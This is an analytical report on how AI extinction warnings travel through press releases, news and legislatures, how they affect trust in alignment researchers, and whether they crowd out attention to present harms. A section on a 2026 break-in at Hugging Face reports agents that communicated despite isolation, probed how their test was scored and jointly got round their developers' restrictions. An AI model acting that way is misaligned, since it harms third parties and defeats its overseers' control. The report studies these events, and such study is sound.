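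*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The results for causal claims were almost the same as before, with 82 per cent of stories exaggerating after an exaggerated release and 16 per cent after an accurate one. The link also held for animal research but disappeared for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspected their measure of advice was at fault, because it counted even a sensible warning against eating too much chocolate as an exaggeration if the paper had not included one.

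### Would more careful wording have cost them coverage?

In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) found no sign that caveats put journalists off, though campaigners and press officers may assume they do. The study added 534 press releases from scientific journals to the university sample, and only about one in seven of the releases that could be checked contained caveats. Those releases received about as much coverage as the others, and the odds of a caveat appearing in the news were more than nine times higher when the press release included one.

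A randomised trial gives weaker but cleaner evidence. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) worked with nine British press offices on 312 releases. For releases chosen at random, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, or a sentence about whether the study could establish a cause, which press officers could refuse. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of stories when the researchers had tried to align the release's claims with it, and in 52 per cent when they had not. The suggested sentences had no clear effect on whether caveats reached the news, but many releases in the comparison group already had careful wording, so an effect would have been hard to detect. Neither change measurably reduced coverage.

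Findings on news coverage differ. Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news.

Press offices can apparently improve, too. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found overstated causal claims in 28 per cent of relevant releases in 2014 and 13 per cent in 2015, after the first Sumner study had attracted wide publicity. The samples were small, so some or all of the fall could be due to chance.

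### Are AI claims unusual?

Dropping qualifications is not unique to AI. The seven cases cannot show whether it happens more often with AI, because they are not a random sample and several have no paper to compare against. Coxon's post and the extinction statement were themselves the original claims.

King's College London called the 40,000 molecules "highly toxic" in its release, and news headlines were at least as strong, which fits the pattern in Sumner and colleagues' health study. The reward paper fits the pattern less well, because several headlines were not careful even though Oxford's announcement was. In the health study, fewer than one in five stories exaggerated after an accurate release. Journalists had also seen Cohen's more dramatic tweet, which may explain the difference.

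Claims about AI catastrophe may also be retold more times. Sumner and colleagues followed research only as far as the newspapers, but some of the AI claims went on to campaigners, legislators and ministers. If two-thirds of the qualifications survived each retelling, about 30 per cent would remain after three. Real losses are less regular, since some people go back to the source and others copy someone else's error.

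The worst headlines also do not represent reporting on AI as a whole. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American newspapers, found a cautious tone and more attention to current effects than to speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes similarly critical coverage in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between 2020 and 2023. But in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen says that reporting tends to follow industry sources and often accepts their claims.

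### A claim that stopped at the newspapers

The seven cases are also weak evidence because nearly all of them are claims that reached a legislature. If unsuccessful claims had the same famous names, deadlines and frightening comparisons, those features would not explain success. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) provides a useful contrast. Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester, published it in the peer-reviewed journal *Acta Astronautica*.

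Astronomers have searched for signs of alien technology for about 60 years and found none. One possible explanation is a "great filter", a barrier that stops nearly all life from becoming an advanced civilisation or surviving as one. Garrett proposed that AI is such a barrier. He assumed that other technical civilisations arise in our galaxy and that they all develop AI, then superintelligence, early on. They might use AI in weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might decide that its makers were a nuisance and release a deadly virus. Settling several planets would protect a civilisation, but space travel develops much more slowly than AI. Garrett therefore estimated that a typical technical civilisation lasts 100 to 200 years.

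He then used the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which civilisations appear by how long they last. On optimistic assumptions, one appears in the galaxy every century. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at any time, and astronomers would probably miss them.

Garrett's explanation fits the silence, but so do many others. He noted that biologists' estimates for the emergence of life and intelligence are many orders of magnitude lower than the optimistic ones. If a civilisation appeared only once every 10 million years and lasted a million, the galaxy would be empty about nine-tenths of the time, even if AI played no part. His figure of 100 to 200 years also came from his assumption about AI, not from observations of aliens.

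Another difficulty is that a superintelligence might outlive its makers. Garrett himself wrote that machines would be well suited to spreading through the galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that it is hard to see why a civilisation with advanced AI and autonomous industry would not send out at least quiet probes. AI can explain the silence only if the machines usually perish too, stay at home or escape notice.

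*Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) offered a different explanation that requires no catastrophe. Civilisations may last a long time but soon switch to technologies that people on Earth cannot detect. Suppose a technology improves a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. That takes about 20 doublings, or 100 years if each takes five years. Garrett put this period into the same equation in place of a civilisation's lifetime and again got one or two detectable civilisations. We therefore cannot tell from the silence whether alien civilisations died out or switched technologies.

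Garrett also changed his 2024 claim when he retold it in The Conversation, reducing the typical lifetime to perhaps "less than 100 years" and adding 2040 as the estimated date for superintelligence on Earth. The Debrief reported "a mere 200 years" and called the theory a "chilling warning", though it kept the words "if true". IFLScience said in its headline that the great filter was nearly upon us. Universe Today also covered the paper, and ScienceAlert ran much of the same text.

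No official document seems to have taken up Garrett's paper. An ordinary web search found no parliamentary evidence that cites it, though the search could have missed a footnote. The paper had most of what people added to the successful claims (a well-known institution, a short deadline, nuclear war and a call for strict global regulation), so those features are evidently not enough. Garrett had no campaign group briefing legislators for him, and a government that accepted his argument would have learned nothing new about how to regulate AI. Either could explain the lack of interest, but one case is not enough to tell which mattered.

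Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over AI safety since 2023, and doubts that its argument made it different from the earlier ones. A study of Coxon's post alone could easily attribute to his wording a response that was due more to timing.

A better study would start with a list of claims made before anyone knew which would reach policy. The 81 peer-reviewed papers that Bareis and colleagues analysed would be a reasonable choice. *Science cited in policy documents* found that policy documents cite 3.9 per cent of papers on average. At that rate, they would cite about three of the 81.

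## Effects on the credibility of alignment research

Extinction warnings could reduce trust in alignment researchers by making their field sound like science fiction, or increase it by persuading people that the subject matters. Hardly anyone has measured either effect. Most surveys measure belief in the warnings or trust in AI companies, not trust in alignment researchers, and someone can fear AI while distrusting everyone who works on it. The evidence about AI researchers' views is the most detailed. There is less about the public's views, and the evidence about lawmakers' views consists mostly of remarks to journalists.

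### AI researchers

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers and asked what one thing about AI worried them most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the 4,260 completed surveys. About 3 per cent of the answers to that question named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) or malicious use (11 per cent). Alignment and control accounted for 4 per cent. One respondent complained that people see AI as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

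O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3 per cent a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure is good evidence that few AI researchers put extinction first. It does not contradict AI Impacts' surveys, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading. The 3 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Adding the answers about alignment, disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears brings the total to at most 12 per cent. The question was about worries, so the answers cannot show whether respondents trust alignment researchers.

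A much smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025), addresses that question more directly. It covers 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about 10 per cent of those invited. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

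The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

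Industry respondents were the most likely to call the risks overstated and the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. This suggests that researchers can doubt the warnings and still respect the work. However, the safety group had only about ten members and the industry group fewer than twenty. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that funded the survey.

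Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. "Instrumental convergence" is the academic name for Omohundro's idea that survival and resources help with almost any goal, and 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of it. (The abstract's figure of 21 per cent for those who had heard of it counts only those who knew it well or fairly well.) Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, since a researcher who finds the danger implausible has little reason to read about it.

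Field also ran an experiment in which each participant was randomly assigned one of four texts to read: Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. None of the texts significantly changed participants' opinions, and the alarming scenario produced no measurable backlash. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured opinions about AI risk and safety work, not trust in the writers.

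Some researchers have clearly been put off. Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in AI Impacts' survey, Scientific American reported. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a POLITICO report from late 2023, Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of technical systems at Delft University of Technology, prefers the label "systems safety" to "AI safety" because "it's a tainted word now". He blamed the effective altruism movement's dominance of the subject, a broader complaint than one about extinction predictions. These two examples don't show how common the reaction is.

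### Lawmakers and officials

In September 2026, an anonymous ranking member, the most senior Democrat on a House committee, told Axios that Jacob Coxon was wrong and that anyone with "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility". This is the most direct statement by a lawmaker that extinction warnings backfire, but it is one anonymous remark in an article about dozens of members calling for action. The lawmaker also said that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI, so the warning had damaged Coxon's credibility with the lawmaker more than it had reduced the lawmaker's concern about AI.

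A month later, Curi reported that lawmakers and officials of both parties were tired of hearing about catastrophe. They were criticizing the heads of AI companies, whom sources close to the White House and Congress described as a political liability. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Dario Amodei to complain about "panic-inducing commentary". Others disliked hearing promises of prosperity and warnings of doom in the same appearance. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, thought Sam Altman was too willing to accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits.

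Anthropic also lost trust over when it disclosed incidents in which its models had affected government websites, an issue unrelated to any prediction. Amodei did not mention the incidents at a gathering with President Trump in late September, and the company told officials about them on 8 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Axios. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after completing its reviews.

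Some Republicans questioned the executives' motives. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) quotes Representative Troy Downing, a former research scientist, who pointed out that anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work at their own company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) similarly argued that warning about AI while racing to build it can sound like hypocrisy or marketing. This criticism applies to Amodei and Altman, and perhaps to Evan Hubinger, who works for Amodei. It does not apply to an alignment researcher at a university, but nobody has tested whether lawmakers make that distinction.

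Safety researchers gained a great deal of access to government. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* found staff funded by Open Philanthropy in all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had chosen to work on AI. In March 2024, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported that the Commerce Department was rushing to appoint Paul Christiano to the new US AI Safety Institute. Christiano had helped develop the technique that OpenAI used to train its chatbots on people's feedback. He had also put the chance of doom at 50 per cent once AI reaches human level. The article relayed a VentureBeat report of a staff "mutiny" over the planned appointment, but Christiano got the job the following month. Evidently, his warnings lost him the support of some future colleagues but did not outweigh his technical record.

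Researchers with access to lawmakers did not always persuade them. In November 2023, a researcher from the Future of Life Institute urged Representative Ted Lieu to restrict open-source AI models, which anyone can download. Lieu was noncommittal. Of people in the industry who talk about existential threats, he said, "I believe that they believe what they're saying," but he wondered why so few of them pushed for rules on biased facial recognition. By July 2026 he was sponsoring the kill switch bill, and in August his office cited hacks by AI agents as the reason for urgency. Years of briefings may have prepared him for that position, but after the hacks he could argue for it without trusting anyone's forecast.

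### The public

Most Americans do not dismiss warnings of AI catastrophe. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, taken in September 2026. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The share was 70 per cent among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 per cent among those who voted for Trump. Only 26 per cent of respondents thought AI leaders' warnings about existential risk were a marketing stunt.

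Those answers may not reflect firm beliefs. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters said in May and June that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of the whole sample named AI as one of their two most important issues. Many respondents may not have thought much about the risk of extinction before the poll.

Many people who fear AI also distrust the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47 per cent gave both answers. It also found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had changed little since March. The alarm in September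 therefore did not noticeably shift the public's general view of AI.

Americans trust scientists more than executives on AI. Independent scientists were the most trusted group in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that AI researchers at universities and non-profits were among the people Americans trusted most on AI safety, although about one in five trusted nobody. The institute campaigns on AI risk and would have welcomed that result, but the result is consistent with the other poll. Neither poll separates alignment researchers from other scientists.

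The best academic evidence on public views of AI scientists comes from *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), which followed a nationally representative panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025. Respondents rated scientists on qualities such as credibility, prudence and lack of bias. They rated AI scientists below both climate scientists and scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences.

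Extinction warnings could have encouraged that belief, but so could chatbots' mistakes, deepfakes and job losses. The finding is also awkward for alignment researchers, who may share the blame for the unintended consequences they try to prevent. More encouragingly for the field, political ideology predicted views of AI scientists much less than views of climate scientists. Still, a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found a partisan gap in trust that scientists keep the public's interests in mind.

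### Experiments on warnings and trust

No published experiment seems to have tested whether predicting extinction makes people trust an AI researcher less. The closest one, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how reading arguments that AI is dangerous changed participants' estimates of the risk. The argument from expert opinion lowered them. A reader pointed out that the text put the experts' estimate at around 5 per cent, while most people had probably started higher. If so, participants moved towards the experts' estimate, which is a sign of trust.

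Research on climate scientists is more direct. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 of them, cites evidence that they can support widely accepted measures, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions, without losing credibility with the public, though this did not hold for some more specific measures. If AI is similar, a call for safety testing should damage a researcher's credibility less than a call for a ban on superintelligence. But climate scientists can point to decades of temperature records, and someone predicting extinction from AI has no comparable evidence. *Narratives of hope and concern?* adds that researchers know less about what happens when scientists share their personal views and feelings, as Hubinger did in writing about what he and his colleagues "earnestly believe".

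The public's view of a scientist's motives appears to matter a great deal to the scientist's credibility. According to *There is not one public* (2026), earlier studies found more support for scientists' influence on policy when people thought the scientists were acting in the public interest. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018) describes two experiments in which participants read a scientific claim and then a criticism of it. An allegation that the scientist had a conflict of interest lowered belief in the claim as much as an attack on the evidence did. The first experiment used students, and the second found the same result in a sample much closer to the American population. Critics could therefore seriously damage the credibility of alignment research by questioning who pays for it, whether or not the funding has affected the results.

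### A small community with a few large donors

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the main academic criticism of the culture of AI safety. It argues that AI safety is a close community whose forums, career advice, forecasts, prize competitions and research reinforce one another. Michael Cohen's essay on reward-seeking agents, for example, was an entry in a competition run by a fund that already took the danger seriously, and many of the people best placed to discuss it read the same forums. Field's finding that most machine learning experts barely knew the term "instrumental convergence" also fits the picture of a community whose members talk mostly to one another.

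The alignment research community is open to outside scrutiny. Cohen and his co-authors first published the argument in a peer-reviewed journal, and Alex Turner criticised the idea behind it on a public forum. A shared culture can lead researchers to overlook objections without making their arguments wrong.

Money is the other concern. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* estimates that Open Philanthropy, founded by the Facebook billionaire Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had put hundreds of millions of dollars into think tanks and programmes that place staff in government. One biosecurity researcher called this "an epic infiltration". Several critics spoke anonymously because they feared losing funding, which is evidence of how much depended on a few donors. Nancy Connell, who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said managers there pressed researchers to describe problems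 as catastrophic to win grants. The center replied that its work on large biological threats began long before Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016 and was not directed at existential risks.

RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and helped to draft President Biden's executive order that year. That is a good reason to ask who shaped the order. But in January 2024 RAND also published the study that found no significant benefit from chatbots in planning a biological attack, which would be surprising if a donor worried about AI risk had determined its conclusions.

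Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that critics had called its work on pandemics speculative until Covid-19 arrived. He added that experts disagree about AI and that the group had "no desire to paper over it". The pandemic example shows that speculative worries can turn out to be justified, but it does not show which ones will. Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with the movement, argued that Washington could deal with current and existential risks together, and that the critics had wealthy backers of their own.

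Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, said that many people in technology disagree with the movement but "don't have funding or organizations to make a counter-position". If he is right, senators could hear a one-sided account even if every study that reaches them is honest. More funding for sceptical researchers would help correct this and make the claims that survive their scrutiny easier to trust.

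### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead point to a much larger harm in the future. He says this made discrimination and deepfakes look minor while the EU was negotiating its AI Act in 2023, and suggested that only the companies could control what they were building. He notes that executives who called for a pause in March 2023 did not pause, and that Ursula von der Leyen praised voluntary rules seconds after reading out the extinction statement.

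Kayser-Bril infers the motive from the timing and cites no internal company document. Some details also weaken his case. He attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not organise it. He writes that American government documents from 2016 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks, but the White House report of October 2016 described people losing control or dying out.

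The outcome also does not fit the strategy very well. The AI Act places extra duties on the companies that build the most capable models, and California and New York later added their own. Those duties are fairly light, and a rule that large companies can easily afford may hold back smaller competitors, so executives could still have gained from the warnings. But the argument about uncontrollable machines is decades older than OpenAI, and some people who repeat it, including Coxon, have given up money to do so.

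A company can profit from a claim that is both sincere and true, so a legislator who worries about corporate motives should look at the remedy the company proposes. Representative Brad Knott, a North Carolina Republican quoted by Prior, did roughly this when he objected to large firms using government to suppress competition. His objection is a sound reason to reject a licensing scheme written by the biggest companies, but it is not evidence about whether their models are safe.

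### From "safety" to "security"

The British taskforce that Ian Hogarth chaired became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. They said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the US government renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

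The institute may have been renamed because talk of extinction had made "safety" an embarrassing word. Dobbe's remark shows that the label already bothered at least one researcher in 2023. But if ministers had wanted to distance themselves from speculative claims, they would probably have cut the work on loss of control. Instead they ruled out work on bias, a harm with plenty of evidence behind it. In July 2025 the institute announced an international fund for alignment research, initially worth £15 million.

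Politics explains the change from "safety" to "security" at least as well. The Trump administration had just taken office and disliked the language of AI safety. Three days before the British announcement, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain's government also wanted AI to drive economic growth, and "security" sounds less restrictive. The word also suits departments that already deal with weapons and hackers. Minutes of the decision might show that credibility played a part, but there is little sign of it in the public reasons or the institute's later spending.

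### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and reported in August that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another and that hundreds had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

The incident supports part of the speculative case. Cohen and colleagues argued in 2022 that a capable agent would investigate where its reward comes from, and these agents went to great lengths to learn about their scoring. The incident was also stronger evidence than the blackmail test, because the agents attacked a real company rather than a fictional one. It showed that AI systems can work together to get round their developers' restrictions.

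The later steps of the argument have no such support. The agents did not try to secure a reward forever, and OpenAI could still shut them down. A sceptic might see an 80 per cent chance that AI agents will seriously defy their developers, and a 2 per cent chance that such agents would then become powerful enough to kill everyone without anyone stopping them, which makes the risk of extinction 1.6 per cent. If the break-in makes the sceptic certain of the first part, the risk rises only to 2 per cent. It should rise further if the break-in also makes the sceptic doubt that people would stop more capable agents, but one incident that people did stop is limited evidence about that.

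Some alignment researchers make the same distinction. Common Dreams quotes Hubinger as saying that "the risk from present models is low", though he warns about future ones. Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, agreed with Coxon that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Turner had rejected the idea that trained systems generally aim at reward, so he must have been convinced by something other than evidence for that idea. Researchers reach the same frightening conclusion through different arguments, and an incident that supports one argument may have no bearing on the others.

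The break-in gave lawmakers something to discuss besides forecasts. According to Prior, Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the House task force on AI, spoke of recent "warning shots" and feared a "Chernobyl moment". Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, promoted a bill that would have a federal agency write standards for identifying every AI agent on a network, monitoring it and cutting off its access. Lawler said the bill was not about stopping AI. Downing still saw "a false sense of urgency" two months after the break-in.

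## Effects on which risks governments put first

Critics of extinction warnings claim that attention to existential risk crowds out attention to harms AI already causes. A lawmaker who spends an afternoon on AI agents that broke into a company, for example, can't spend it on biased hiring software, and these critics think this happens on a large scale. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

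Judging whether extinction warnings drew attention away from other AI risks requires a comparison with what governments would have done without the warnings, which nobody can observe. Suppose a committee held four hearings on biased software last year and holds six this year. If it would have held eight without the warnings, they crowded out the subject despite the increase. If it would have held only four, the warnings may have helped by interesting its members in AI generally.

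"Attention" to a risk can mean public concern, news coverage, or government funding and regulation. Voters can worry about two dangers at once, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Attention to one danger could therefore reduce attention to another in legislatures even if it doesn't among voters.

### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI threatening humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of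 *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content rather than tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of harm. In May and June they also rated how likely the harm was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table gives the average effect of reading the extinction headlines.

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment to ask | Repeat in June |
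|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

"Not significant" here means not significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. They had registered 69 in advance, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

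The 0.42-point fall in May is the only result that fits the crowding-out claim, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large drop in concern is unlikely but a very small one is possible. The June participants also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

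These experiments cannot show what happens in a legislature. A committee has limited time and must choose between dangers that a participant could rate equally high. Participants also read a few headlines once, whereas campaigners may brief a lawmaker's office for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation as open questions.

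Polls are consistent with the experiments. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) cites a March 2026 survey in which 70 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier. Campaigners had publicised the risk of extinction throughout that year. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for campaign groups, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Because it is hard to keep people interested in extinction, warnings about it probably do not crowd out public concern about other AI risks.

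### News coverage

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI. The articles came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. A language model sorted the harms into categories, and one article could count towards several.

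Societal risks, such as job losses and election manipulation, appeared in 50.6 per cent of the articles, and legal risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, in 32.9 per cent. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 per cent, placing it fifth of six categories, just behind harmful content and ahead of environmental damage, at 1.9 per cent. The researchers left out six other categories that the model could not identify reliably, so existential risk might rank differently in a full list.

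Articles on existential risk could have crowded out other coverage even though they made up only 7.2 per cent of the total. That share is about 1,180 articles, compared with about 2,100 on discrimination and bias. If each article on existential risk had replaced one on discrimination, there would have been over 50 per cent more coverage of discrimination without them. That is an extreme assumption, since editors might equally have dropped stories on other subjects, but the count alone cannot rule it out.

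The averages also don't show when articles ran or how prominent they were. Extinction may have dominated the news for a few weeks in spring 2023, when officials were planning summits and taskforces. A front-page story also counts the same as a short item inside. The researchers could collect only about a quarter of the articles they selected, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team's study of six countries, offers a possible sign of a trade-off between coverage of extinction and coverage of present harms. In the United States, right-wing outlets tended to report the danger of AI annihilating humanity, while left-wing outlets tended to report that chatbots were unreliable. Right-wing outlets covered social, economic and environmental harms in 25.7 per cent of their articles, compared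 with 36.7 per cent for left-wing outlets. However, they gave more coverage than left-wing outlets to misuse and discrimination, which are also present harms, often in the form of complaints that AI was biased against conservatives. Politics explains that pattern better than competition from extinction stories does.

A proper test of the claim about the media would track the same outlets week by week around a surge in extinction coverage, such as the one in September 2026, and check which subjects got less coverage. Until someone does that, the claim is unproven, and its strongest versions are implausible because existential risk makes up a small share of coverage overall.

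### Counting risks in American documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts the risks in 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar count for the reports of 18 state committees on AI. Both use the same list of risks, so their results can be compared. "Detailed" means a document sets out specific measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

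| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Detailed federal documents | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 | 16% |
| Unsafe competition between developers or countries | 251 (37%) | 41 | 5% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 | 61% |
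| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 | 0% |
| Environmental harm | 38 (6%) | 2 | 16% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 | 44% |
| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 | 16% |

AI pursuing its own goals, the risk closest to the superintelligence argument, appears in fewer than half as many federal documents as discrimination does. None of the 18 state reports mentions it, although nearly half of the research papers that Migineishvili and colleagues used for comparison do. California produced one of the state reports but later included loss of control in a law, so a state committee's priorities do not determine what its legislature does.

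Some present harms receive little federal attention, but concern about extinction doesn't explain this well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three AI risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Concentration of power came second (23.5 per cent), behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent). Only 21 federal documents mention concentration of power, and only one discusses it in any detail. Security flaws and competition appear in far more documents than AI pursuing its own goals does, so they had more opportunity to displace it.

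These counts have serious limits. They give a narrow proposal that is never adopted the same weight as a major executive order, and they leave out general laws on discrimination or fraud that also apply to AI. A language model sorted the federal documents, and MIT's *Risk Subdomain* warns that the model tends to find risks in documents that merely use the language of governance. The "own goals" row also covers less than existential risk. AI with dangerous capabilities, a category that includes both self-copying systems and help with weapons, is mentioned in 123 documents, some of which may also be counted in the "own goals" row. The period covered ends before the bills of July and September 2026.

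### The Senate's doomsday forum

Participants argued openly over which risks to put first at a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December 2023. It was one of nine AI forums that Chuck Schumer convened that autumn. The others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, so extinction did not dominate the programme.

Bourgon (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, acknowledged present harms, citing a family member whose graphic design business might soon fail because of AI image generators. Bourgon also said that existing systems posed no existential threat, but argued that developers might build smarter-than-human AI within a decade or even a few years, while the research needed to align it could take generations. Bourgon therefore wanted controls first: a federal office empowered to license the most advanced development, a registry of advanced AI chips, and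 an international coalition that would bar everyone, including armed forces, from building smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe.

Omaar (2023), in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, objected to the language of the debate, especially Ian Hogarth's phrase "God-like AI". Like the MP Aaron Bell, Omaar compared fears about AI to fears that CERN's particle collider would destroy the Earth. The collider caused no such disaster, and Omaar thought that halting physics research would have been a mistake. But policymakers could not tell which AI experts were right, so Omaar proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define artificial general intelligence, develop tests for it, watch for its arrival and plan what to do afterwards.

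The collider comparison is a good reason to ask for evidence, since it shows that frightening predictions can be wrong, but the safety of a particle accelerator has no bearing on the safety of an AI system. Omaar's institute also depends on having enough time to respond after detection. Bourgon expected loss of control to follow soon after smarter-than-human AI became possible, in which case an alarm at that point might come too late. If progress is slower, the institute would cost far less than Bourgon's controls and might achieve as much.

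Omaar made a version of the crowding-out claim by warning that dogmatic narratives "should not drown out pragmatic discussions". But Omaar proposed a better way to study advanced AI, not a law on discrimination. The two witnesses disagreed about how to handle the same distant risk, and a senator could have accepted either proposal without taking anything from work on present harms.

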